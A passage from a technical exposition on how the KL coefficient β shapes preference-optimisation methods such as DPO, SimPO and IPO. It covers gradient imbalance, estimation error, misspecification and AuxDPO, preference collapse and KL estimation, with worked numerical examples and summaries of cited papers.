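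The gradient on the rejected response is π⁺/π⁻ times as large as the gradient on the chosen response. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, so the gradient on the rejected response is five times as large.

As π⁻ approaches zero, σ(−βΔ) shrinks in proportion to π⁻ raised to the power β, so the gradient on the chosen response vanishes. When β is below 1, σ(−βΔ) shrinks more slowly than π⁻, so the gradient on the rejected response grows without limit. Suppose π⁻ falls by a factor of a million from its starting value and π⁺ does not change. At β = 0.1, the gradient on the chosen response drops to 40% of its initial size, and the gradient on the rejected response grows 400,000-fold. At β = 0.5, the chosen response's gradient drops to 0.2% of its initial size, and the rejected response's gradient grows 2,000-fold.

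The "3D" in the title stands for three effects that Yan and colleagues attribute to this imbalance: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. They observed all three in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses' probability rose at first and later declined, while the probability of responses outside the data increased.

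But the imbalance depends on the choice of variable. Chen and colleagues point out that the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities, −βσ(−βΔ) and +βσ(−βΔ), are equal in size and opposite in sign. A language model computes probabilities from scores called logits, and changing the logit of a tiny probability hardly alters that probability, which cancels the factor 1/π⁻. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients on individual token logits have the same scale for both responses. The growing gradient therefore does not mean that the network's parameters receive ever larger updates.

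The same issue weakens their comparison with reward models. They argue that reward models avoid the problem because the gradients on the two rewards are equal and opposite, but DPO's gradients on its two implicit rewards are also equal and opposite. The chosen response can still become less likely during DPO because the two responses share tokens and parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one.

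Their experiments with larger models give mixed support. They trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using responses either from the Baichuan2 family or from elsewhere. A model's own rejected responses start with a higher probability, which should take longer to approach zero. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with full marks rose from 32% to 37% when both responses came from the family, and fell to 27% when neither did. The 33-billion-parameter model improved from 44% to 47% in both cases. The two kinds of data also differ in content and quality, so the results do not isolate the effect of the gradients.

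One proposed remedy is to give the chosen and rejected responses different coefficients. Yan and colleagues kept the chosen response's coefficient at 0.1 and lowered the rejected one's, but going below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement on a poetry task. Chen and colleagues instead raise the chosen response's coefficient as the policy comes to favour it, up to twice the usual β. This makes the gradients on log-probabilities unequal in order to balance those on probabilities. Their best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points for each. DPO scored slightly higher on the Arena-Hard benchmark. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reweights the two gradients and gives a proof that the imbalance then shrinks during training.

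### The same coupling without a reference policy

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) has no reference policy, so its β cannot be a KL coefficient. Its loss is −log σ(βm − γ), where m is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's, and γ is a target that βm should exceed. The gradient with respect to m is −βσ(γ − βm), so β appears both as a multiplier and inside the sigmoid, as it does in DPO's gradient.

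Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, object to treating this β as a simple scaling factor. They set γ aside and look at how the gradient varies across pairs:

| | Wrongly ordered pair, m = −0.5 | Tied pair, m = 0 | Well-separated pair, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient at β = 5 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Size of gradient at β = 10 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.07 |

Doubling β roughly doubles the gradient on the wrongly ordered pair and cuts it by more than 80% on the well-separated one. A higher learning rate would scale all three gradients equally. Raising β therefore also reduces the relative influence of pairs the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which changing the learning rate cannot do.

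Fan and colleagues replace this filter with an explicit one. They divide m by the absolute sum of the two average log-probabilities, which they treat as a constant when computing gradients. Any common factor such as β cancels, and the ratio lies between −1 and 1. Training pushes the ratio towards a target, ξ, and pairs that have passed it have almost no effect. They set ξ at the 95th percentile of the ratios measured before training for datasets with small differences between responses, and at the 99.9th for datasets with large ones.

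In four tests with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's. Without the cut-off at ξ, the loss pulls well-separated pairs back towards the target, and in one test the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

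## What is held fixed when β changes

Two of the earlier results hold different things fixed as β changes, so both are correct even though they seem to conflict, including when training reaches the minimum of the loss. With the range of possible margins fixed, the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues on the error in the margin grows at both extremes of β. In the two-response example, where people's preferences are fixed, that error only falls as β rises.

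### One pair compared 400 times

A single pair is enough to show the difference. Suppose n people compare two responses, and the policy's only parameter is the margin Δ. The predicted share of votes for the better response is p = σ(βΔ). Let a be 1 if a person votes for the better response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one vote is a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to Δ is β(a − p).

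The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative at the true margin, and it measures how much one vote reveals about Δ. Since a has variance p(1 − p), the information in one vote is β²p(1 − p), and n independent votes carry n times as much. In large samples, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is the inverse of the total, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

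Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive the same information for policies with many parameters. The classical theorem about Fisher information gives only a lower bound on an unbiased estimator's error. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, prove an upper bound for regularised maximum likelihood. Under mild conditions, its mean squared error is at most (1 − r)⁻⁴ times the inverse of the regularised information, where r is a "local consistency radius" between 0 and 1. At r = 0.1 the factor is 1.5, so the formula is a fair guide to the actual error when r is small.

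Using the formula requires specifying the true margin at each β. The table does this in two ways for n = 400. Its figures are original calculations from the formula, not published results.

| β | Error in margin if the true reward difference is 1 | Error in margin if the optimal margin is 1 | Share preferring the better response if the optimal margin is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
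| 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 73.1% |
| 2.4 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.123 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.74 | 99.995% |

If the true reward difference is 1, p is 73.1% at every β. The standard error is then 1/√(400 × 0.197), or 0.113, for the estimated reward difference and 0.113/β for the margin.

If the optimal margin is held at 1 instead, the true reward difference must equal β. At β = 0.1, the expected vote is 210 to 190, and chance typically moves this by 10 votes, which shifts the estimated margin by 1. At β = 5, only about 2.7 of the 400 people are expected to vote for the worse response, and the estimate depends on how many actually do. At β = 10, nearly every sample is unanimous and gives no finite estimate, so 0.74 is only a formal value. The error is therefore U-shaped in β, with its minimum where β times the margin is about 2.4 and 92% of people agree. The best β would be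 24 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.24 for a margin of 10, so even here no single β is best for every pair.

A developer who tries several values of β on one dataset is in the fixed-reward case, because the preference labels have already been collected and don't depend on β. Fixing the margin instead means comparing different datasets, whose annotators agree more strongly at larger β. Such datasets can arise in a simulation that chooses the optimal policy first and then generates labels from σ(βΔ).

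### Why the reward estimate does not depend on β

With a single pair, as in the earlier example of 69 votes out of 100, changing β changes only the margin that fits the votes. The same is true for any number of prompts and responses, as long as β times the policy's log-ratios can take the same set of values at every β.

A policy that can represent any distribution meets this condition, and so does a log-linear policy with unconstrained parameters. The log-linear policy's margin is (θ − θ_ref)ᵀ(φ_w − φ_l), where φ_w and φ_l are the features of the two responses, so multiplying θ − θ_ref by 1/β cancels β exactly. The fitted reward is therefore the same at every β, even if no parameter vector matches the true reward.

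A limit on the parameters breaks the condition, which is how the U-shape enters the theorem by Chowdhury and colleagues. The theorem assumes that policy scores are at most α₀ in absolute value and that the policy class contains the optimal policy. With a uniform reference policy, as in the two-response example, the margin can then be at most 2α₀. The optimal margin is 1/β, so for α₀ = 1 the class contains the optimal policy only if β is at least 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 10 but the largest allowed margin is 2. DPO could not estimate a reward difference above 0.2, however many votes it had, and the theorem would not apply.

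Keeping this pair in the class requires an α₀ of at least 1/(2β). At that minimum, βα₀ is 1/2 for every β, so the smallest logistic slope γ stays at 0.105 and the factor 1/(γβ) in the bound becomes 9.5/β. The exponential factor no longer depends on β, so the bound falls as β rises, as the error does with a fixed reward.

Even when the margin is fixed, the bound grows faster than the true error. The proof combines the smallest possible slope with the largest possible noise, but the two cannot occur on the same pair, because where the slope is small, nearly all votes agree and the gradient has little noise. Combining them for the single pair at β = 5 would give an error of 0.75 instead of 0.12.

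### Bounds that match in sample size but not in β

Han and colleagues ask which pairs a developer should send to annotators when labels cost much more than generating responses. To answer, they prove upper and lower bounds on the regularised gap of a policy trained with DPO. A small error in the parameters produces a gap of approximately

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat\theta})\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\!\top} I(\theta^*)\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

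I(θ\*) is the Fisher information of the policy. It measures how much response probabilities change when the parameters change, so a parameter error in a direction that barely affects the policy gets little weight.

A second matrix, Σ_D, describes the comparisons. For each pair, take the gradient of the implicit reward difference with respect to the parameters and multiply it by its own transpose. Σ_D is the average of these products over the pairs that the developer chooses to label. With n comparisons, both bounds on the gap are proportional to

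$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big),$$

where the inverse covers only directions that comparisons can reveal. The trace is large when the policy is sensitive to some direction about which the chosen pairs provide little information.

For log-linear policies, the dependence on β can be traced through the proof. The implicit reward difference contains a factor of β, so Σ_D is β² times a matrix V of feature differences. The gap formula contributes another factor of β. The upper bound then becomes

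$$\frac{M}{4\kappa_0^2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)V^{-1}\big)}{\beta n},$$

where M limits how much the policy's Fisher information can vary within the class, and κ₀ is the smallest logistic slope that the class allows. The lower bound is also proportional to 1/(βn), but it has no factor of 1/κ₀², because its proof uses the largest slope, 1/4, instead.

The two bounds therefore agree on how the gap depends on the number of comparisons and the choice of pairs, but not on how it depends on β. If no policy in the class gives any response a probability below 10%, then 1/κ₀², whose minimum is 16, is about 24 at β = 0.1 and about 100 million at β = 1. For general policies, the upper bound also has a factor missing from the lower bound, equal to the number of learnable directions divided by the allowed probability of failure.

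Both bounds keep the parameter set fixed as β changes, as does the theorem by Chowdhury and colleagues. If the range of rewards were fixed instead, κ₀ would no longer depend on β, but the parameter set would have to widen as β fell, and M could then become very large at small β.

For the pair compared 400 times, the gap formula gives an expected regularised gap of 0.00125 at β = 1. Raising β to 5 reduces the gap to about 0.0003 if the true reward difference is held at 1, but increases it to about 0.007 if the optimal margin is held at 1. This explains why the fast-rate results of Zhao and colleagues, who limit the range of rewards, improve with a larger β, while the U-shaped bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, who limit the range of policies, eventually worsens.

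### Choosing which pairs to label

The factor β² in Σ_D is the same for every pair of responses, so for a given θ\* it does not affect which pairs minimise the trace. θ\* is unknown before anyone has voted, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy's parameters instead. For log-linear policies, the resulting choice of pairs does not depend on β. They prove that this choice is within a constant factor of the best one, and that the factor depends on how far θ\* is from the reference.

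The criterion also leaves out the slope p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown rewards. It can therefore select pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, although votes on those pairs provide little information. Schacht and colleagues make a similar simplification by treating every option as equally likely to be picked when they choose which images to show a user.

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, choosing pairs with the reference parameters worked almost as well as choosing them with the true ones. Both led to smaller gaps than picking pairs uniformly at random. Picking responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did worst. In the simplest simulation, it hardly improved with more labels. The reference policy was highly uneven there, so sampling from it kept producing the same few responses to compare.

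They then trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons of IMDb reviews. In one test, the method chose 175 prompts from a pool of 1,000, and in another it chose one pair from eight responses to each prompt. In both, the selected data gave a higher reward at a given KL divergence than an arbitrary selection. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged the outputs. Models trained on the selected pairs again won more often at all three sampling temperatures.

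These experiments support the choice of pairs, but they do not show how estimation error depends on β. The IMDb runs used several values of β, but only to trace the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

All the bounds above assume that some policy in the class is exactly optimal. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so it may be unable to express the true reward, however well it is trained. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO learns in this case.

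Each policy in the class corresponds to one implicit reward function. With unlimited data, DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward r minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big),$$

where r\* is the true reward, p_ij is the predicted share of people who prefer response i to response j, and n_ij is the number of times the pair appears in the data. Geometrically, this is a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policies can express. If the true reward is in the set, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise, pairs that appear more often pull harder on the result.

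Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which this projection makes the policy worse than the reference. The example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3 and has an expected reward of 1.

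The second response is the best, and a negative θ makes it more likely. But suppose that 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, with five for each of the other two pairs. People usually prefer the first response to the third, and raising θ is the only way to fit this preference, but it also makes the second response less likely. DPO ends at θ = 0.40, where the policy picks the best response 21% of the time and the expected reward is 0.90.

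Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model could not reduce reward in this way. The reference policy is in the policy class and has zero KL penalty, so the policy that maximises penalised reward must have at least as much reward as the reference.

The figures for DPO correspond to β = 1. This policy is log-linear with no limit on θ, so DPO's implicit reward does not depend on β, and θ is 0.40/β. An original calculation from the same example gives the results at other values:

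| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ found by DPO | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the best response after DPO | 0.0003 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Expected reward after DPO | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Optimal θ for the KL-penalised objective | −20 | −1.0 | −0.053 |
| Expected reward at the optimal θ | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.02 |

DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction at every β, and a larger β only reduces how far it moves. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never gives the best response. Its expected reward is close to the reference's only because the response it gives instead happens to have average reward. The shortfall from the optimal policy is largest at β = 0.1 and smallest at β = 10, where both the DPO policy and the optimal policy are still close to the reference.

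### Why more data do not help

The counts affect θ only through their proportions, so collecting 50 million comparisons of the first and third responses and five million of each other pair would give the same θ. More data in the same proportions would reduce random error around the projection but would not move it. Better coverage by the reference policy would not help either, since it already gives every response a probability of one third.

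Changing the mix of pairs does help. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ends at θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 1.17. The failure therefore depends on an uneven mix of pairs. If both responses in every comparison came from the uniform reference policy, as the standard analysis assumes, the three pairs would appear equally often and DPO would improve the policy. The mix can be uneven when a dataset contains responses from other models or when someone filters the pairs.

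It can also arise from deliberately choosing informative pairs. In the analysis by Han and colleagues, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly DPO approaches the optimal policy, because the policy class contains that policy. If the class does not contain it, the choice also affects which policy DPO approaches. A selection rule that reduces random error could then make the final policy worse.

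### What a large β does to the approximation

Gopalan and colleagues analyse general policies by treating implicit rewards as linear in the parameters near the reference policy. They prove that a large enough β makes the error in this approximation as small as desired. The implicit rewards that DPO might learn stay within a bounded range, so the parameters can move only a distance of order 1/β. The error in the implicit reward is of order β times the square of that distance, so it is also of order 1/β.

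Applied to the KL-penalised objective, the same kind of approximation gives the optimal parameters as

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_{\rm ref}+\frac1\beta F^{-1}A\,r^*,$$

where F is the Fisher information of the reference policy and each column of A is the gradient of one response's probability. In the three-response example, this gives θ = −0.5/β. At β = 10, that is −0.050, within about 5% of the exact optimum. At β = 1, it is −0.50, only half the optimal distance, and at β = 0.1 it is −5 instead of −20.

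A large β therefore makes the theory more accurate without correcting DPO's direction. The usual values of β for DPO are well below the range the theory covers.

### AuxDPO

The approximate formula shows how to reduce DPO's sensitivity to the mix of pairs. Many different reward functions lead to the same θ\*, and two of them are equivalent in this way if A times their difference is zero. DPO fits its implicit reward to the true reward itself, although an implicit reward equivalent to the true one would be enough.

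Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO method adds an offset δ to the implicit reward of each response and fits the offsets together with the policy, under the constraint Aδ = 0. The offsets can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent, without changing which θ is optimal.

In the example at β = 1, the policy with θ = −0.5 has implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a shared constant. Offsets of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 satisfy the constraint, because the first two responses have opposite gradients at the reference and the third has none. Adding these offsets to the implicit rewards gives 0, 1 and −1, which are the true rewards minus 1. Every predicted preference rate then matches the data exactly, so the fit no longer depends on how often each pair appears.

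AuxDPO found θ = −0.50 with both the uneven and the even mix, giving an expected reward of 1.20. This is much higher than DPO's 0.90 on the uneven data, but below the 1.42 that the best policy in the class earns at β = 1. AuxDPO corrects the direction but stops at the optimum given by the large-β approximation.

With real data, the method learns two offsets for each comparison. When few parameters are trainable, it can enforce the constraint exactly. For larger models, it adds a penalty for breaking the constraint within each batch and a small term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero.

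Without that term, zero offsets may be the only solution. A model with 8 billion trainable parameters has far more parameters than there are offsets for a few hundred thousand comparisons, so the gradients of the responses can be linearly independent. If they are, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Such a model can probably also fit the training pairs without offsets. The theory, which assumes unlimited data and a restricted policy, therefore describes full fine-tuning less well than it describes training with few parameters.

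### Results with language models

Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested whether each scored the better response higher in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model.

| | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +14.1% | +43.3% |
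| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | −8.2% | +18.4% |

The largest model was also tested on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when the training data came from MMLU-Pro, with AuxDPO at 52.0% and DPO at 46.6%. AuxDPO also scored higher than IPO in nearly every test. It needed more memory than DPO, using 82 gigabytes rather than 29 on each of six of the eight processors used for the largest model.

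In further tests, AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter in it was trained, as misspecification would predict. It also had an advantage when every parameter could change, but misspecification is a weaker explanation for that result. The extra offsets might help there for another reason, such as absorbing noise in individual labels.

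## What happens as β goes to zero or infinity

Chowdhury and colleagues describe two sets of limits, both correct. The first set is for the KL-penalised objective. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and when β is infinite, it equals the reference policy. They use the second set to explain their error bound, which concerns the DPO loss. At β = 0, both responses in a pair are equally preferred, which makes learning impossible, and when β is infinite, preferences are certain. Dividing the DPO loss by β, as Kruzhilov proposes, gives a third set of limits.

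### Three limits

| | β approaches zero | β approaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for a fixed reward | Always gives the response with the highest reward | Equals the reference policy |
| DPO loss for a fixed policy | Every predicted preference is one half, and the loss is log 2 | Predictions become certain, and the loss is zero or infinite |
| Centred DPO loss divided by β | −Δ/2, which has no finite minimum | max(−Δ, 0), a hard-margin loss |

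In the first row, the reward is fixed and the policy changes. The limit at zero holds only if the reference policy can produce the best response, and the optimal policy can still be far from that limit when β seems small. Suppose the best response has a reward 0.1 above all the others, and the reference policy produces it once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 2.7 times in a million. β has to fall to about 0.007 before the optimal policy produces it half the time.

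The second row holds the policy, and therefore the margin, fixed. This is the right limit for explaining the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, because that bound fixes the range of margins.

Training does not hold the margin fixed. In the two-response example, where 73.1% of people prefer the better response, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β, and its lowest value is 0.582 at every positive β. As β falls, this minimum moves out to ever larger margins, while the loss at any given margin approaches log 2, or 0.693. At β = 0 the loss is flat and the minimum has disappeared. The best policies therefore approach one that always picks the better response, even though the limiting loss is the same for every policy. (A real training run at a tiny β may never leave the reference policy, because of the dead zone.)

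Dividing the centred loss by β, as in the third row, removes the flatness. For the same pair, the average loss approaches −0.231Δ as β approaches zero. This limit keeps falling as the margin grows, and would do so even with a majority of only 51%. As β approaches infinity, the average loss becomes 0.269Δ for positive margins and 0.731|Δ| for negative ones, so the minimum is at zero, the reference policy. When people disagree about a pair, dividing by β therefore makes the limits of the loss match those of the objective.

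Kruzhilov also trained models with the linear loss at β = 0, using AdamW. These runs were less stable than those at any positive β. The loss has no target margin, so the learning rate, gradient clipping and length of training determine how far the policy moves. He treats β = 0 as a limiting case and does not recommend it as a default.

### When every label agrees

If all the labels for a pair agree, the hard-margin loss is zero at every positive margin, so even an infinite β no longer pulls the policy back to the reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that in this case the optimal policy under the ordinary DPO loss gives the rejected response probability zero, however large β is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that people always prefer must have an infinitely higher reward than the alternative,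 and dividing an infinite difference by β leaves it infinite.

The loss for such a pair reaches 0.01 at a margin of 46 when β = 0.1 and at a margin of 0.46 when β = 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. β therefore affects the policy if training stops early, but it doesn't affect the limit that the policy would eventually approach.

This can happen even when people are not unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small sample. At that rate, five voters would all agree about a third of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

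Larger samples do not always help. In the earlier case of 400 people, β = 10 and a true margin of 1, the chance that all of them prefer the better response is

$$\sigma(10)^{400}\approx 0.98,$$

and DPO then has no finite estimate. In most of the remaining cases exactly one person dissents, and the estimated margin is log(399)/10, or 0.60. No sample of this size can give a finite estimate above 0.60. A dissenting vote becomes more likely than not only after about 15,000 comparisons. With the same margin at β = 5, the chance of a unanimous sample is 7%.

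If we hold the reward difference at 1 instead of holding the margin fixed, 400 people will almost never be unanimous. For an existing dataset, the choice of β neither creates nor removes the problem.

With more responses, the estimate can be infinite even if no single response wins every time. This happens whenever the responses split into two groups and the first group wins every comparison between them. Raising every reward in the first group by the same amount then always improves the fit, because it doesn't affect comparisons within either group. A limit on the parameters, like the one in the theorem by Chowdhury and colleagues, keeps the estimate finite but makes it depend on the limit as well as the votes.

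Azar and colleagues demonstrated the failure with three responses and one comparison of each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. They trained a policy with one free score per response for 18,000 steps, and at every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving the first response. They also found that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. Such responses are likely to be common with text, where there are many possible responses and few comparisons of each.

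Two-stage RLHF has the same infinite optimum in principle. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model and the model underfits unanimous labels, which keeps its rewards finite. The rewards divided by β are then finite too. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although early stopping can partly replace it.

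### A bounded target

The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a win rate, the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from the policy μ that generated the data. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the term opposing the KL penalty is always finite. Using a win rate also avoids assuming that a single reward explains all preferences.

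The optimal margin between two responses is the difference in their win rates divided by β. IPO learns this margin by regression on individual labels. It uses each labelled pair twice, in the preferred order with a target of 1/β and in reverse with a target of zero. The average of the two squared errors is the IPO loss stated earlier, (Δ − 1/(2β))², plus a constant.

If a share p of voters prefers the first response, this loss is lowest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β), while DPO's loss is lowest at Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

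| Share preferring the first response | DPO margin times β | IPO margin times β |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.50 |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50 |

In DPO, an increase in label agreement from 99% to 99.99% moves the margin as much as an increase from 50% to 99%. In IPO, the increase from 99% to 99.99% barely moves the margin. If the labels are unanimous and the reference policy is evenly split between the two responses, IPO produces the preferred response 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. In IPO, β therefore controls the distance from the reference policy across its full range of values, from zero to infinity.

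IPO achieves this by converging to a different policy. In the two-response example at β = 1, the optimal margin under the Bradley–Terry reward is 1, but IPO converges to 0.23 even with unlimited data. The squared loss therefore replaces the margin that DPO failed to estimate from 400 unanimous votes with one that a finite sample can always estimate. A comparison of the two methods at the same β is also unequal because IPO stays closer to the reference.

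IPO's fixed target can be too small to correct a strong bias in the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds 1/(2β) to the reference policy's log-ratio, which is an increase of 5 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 400 times as likely as the preferred one, its log-ratio of preferred to rejected is about −6. A policy with zero IPO loss then has a log-ratio of about −1, so it still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that the loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both could fall a thousandfold without changing the loss.

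The experiments by Azar and colleagues used at most four responses and no language model, so they confirm the mechanism but provide little evidence about performance on text. IPO's bounded target prevents infinite margins but does not correct wrong labels. When Chowdhury and colleagues tested IPO on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, its mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.82, below DPO's 0.88.

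IPO's optimum also depends on which responses people compare, because the win rate is an average over μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed sampling distribution, some set of preferences leads IPO to favour the wrong response. Suppose that 51% of people prefer response C to A and 51% prefer C to B, while 99% prefer A to B. With uniform sampling, A's win rate is 66% and C's is 51%, so a policy that starts from a uniform reference gives A most often, although C beats both A and B. IPO ranks the responses correctly if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

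Repeated training can approach the limit of zero β even if β stays fixed. If each trained policy becomes the next reference policy and the reward stays the same, ten rounds at β = 1 give exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Chen, He and colleagues study loops in which the policy also generates the next comparisons. They prove that with aggressive updates and mostly self-generated data, IPO can collapse onto extreme policies when preferences have a clear order, and can oscillate when preferences are cyclic. DPO behaves similarly in their analysis.

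### Preference collapse

When β is small, even a finite and perfectly accurate reward can lead to a policy that almost ignores the minority's preference. This is a problem on questions of taste or opinion, where a developer may want the model's answers to reflect how people are divided. If 51% of people prefer one response and the reference policy is evenly split, the optimal policy gives that response 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

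Setting β = 1 does not solve the problem when the reference policy is uneven. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty passes the reference policy's imbalance on to the trained policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer response B to response A, but the reference policy gives A 99 times as often. At β = 1, the optimal policy chooses B 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1 it chooses B 37% of the time, and at β = 0.05, 97%. A β of about 0.08 would reproduce the 60% for this pair, but a pair that the reference policy splits evenly needs β = 1, so no single value works for both. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, and they prove that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family does not remove the bias.

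Such imbalances appeared in tests of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B that compared two generated responses to each prompt. The reference model's relative probability for the first response was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may explain part of this. If every token has probability one half, a 20-token response is 1,024 times as likely as a 30-token one.

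The evidence is also hard to interpret because these are probabilities of exact wordings, so a large difference in probability between two sentences does not establish that a minority opinion has disappeared. For example, a model might recommend tea and coffee equally often even though one particular sentence about tea is 1,000 times as likely as one about coffee.

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues look for a term R(π) to add to the reward so that the optimal policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r). This policy reproduces the Bradley–Terry preference rate for every pair. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives, for each response,

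$$r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=\text{constant}.$$

At the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only −log π affects which policy is optimal. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are. This matching regulariser is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, and its coefficient must be 1 if the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale.

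The matching regulariser failed when applied directly to text. Xiao and colleagues found that OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with the matching regulariser and about 7 with the KL penalty, where high perplexity means that a model gives its own tokens low probability. Some responses with the matching regulariser were unreadable. The regulariser favours high entropy, which spreads probability over all possible strings, nearly all of them nonsense. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, so the policy would give a single sensible response half the time only if its reward were 108 higher than that of every other string.

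The conditional version applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and applies the ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 to all others. Among responses above the threshold, the optimal policy still matches the reward model's preferences.

They tested this version with PPO on Anthropic's dialogues, measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. They also divided the learned reward by different values of β, and the conditional version had the lower divergence at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. But the method is designed to reduce this divergence, which measures agreement with a reward model rather than with people.

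Matching wordings can also distort opinions. If there are ten times as many acceptable ways to recommend tea as coffee, and people like all of them equally, the matching policy recommends tea ten times as often as coffee.

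## Gradient error from estimating the KL penalty

Online methods such as PPO cannot compute the KL divergence exactly, because it is an average over every response the policy could give. The policy also changes with each update, so an average computed before an update is out of date after it. These methods therefore estimate the penalty from a few sampled responses to each prompt, whereas DPO does not need to estimate it.

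An update follows the gradient of expected reward, minus β times an estimate of the KL divergence's gradient. If that estimate has a bias b and a random error e, the update is off by β(b + e), so doubling β doubles both parts of this error. Sampling more responses shrinks the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

### Three estimates of the divergence

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas for a response sampled from the policy. With u for the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), they are

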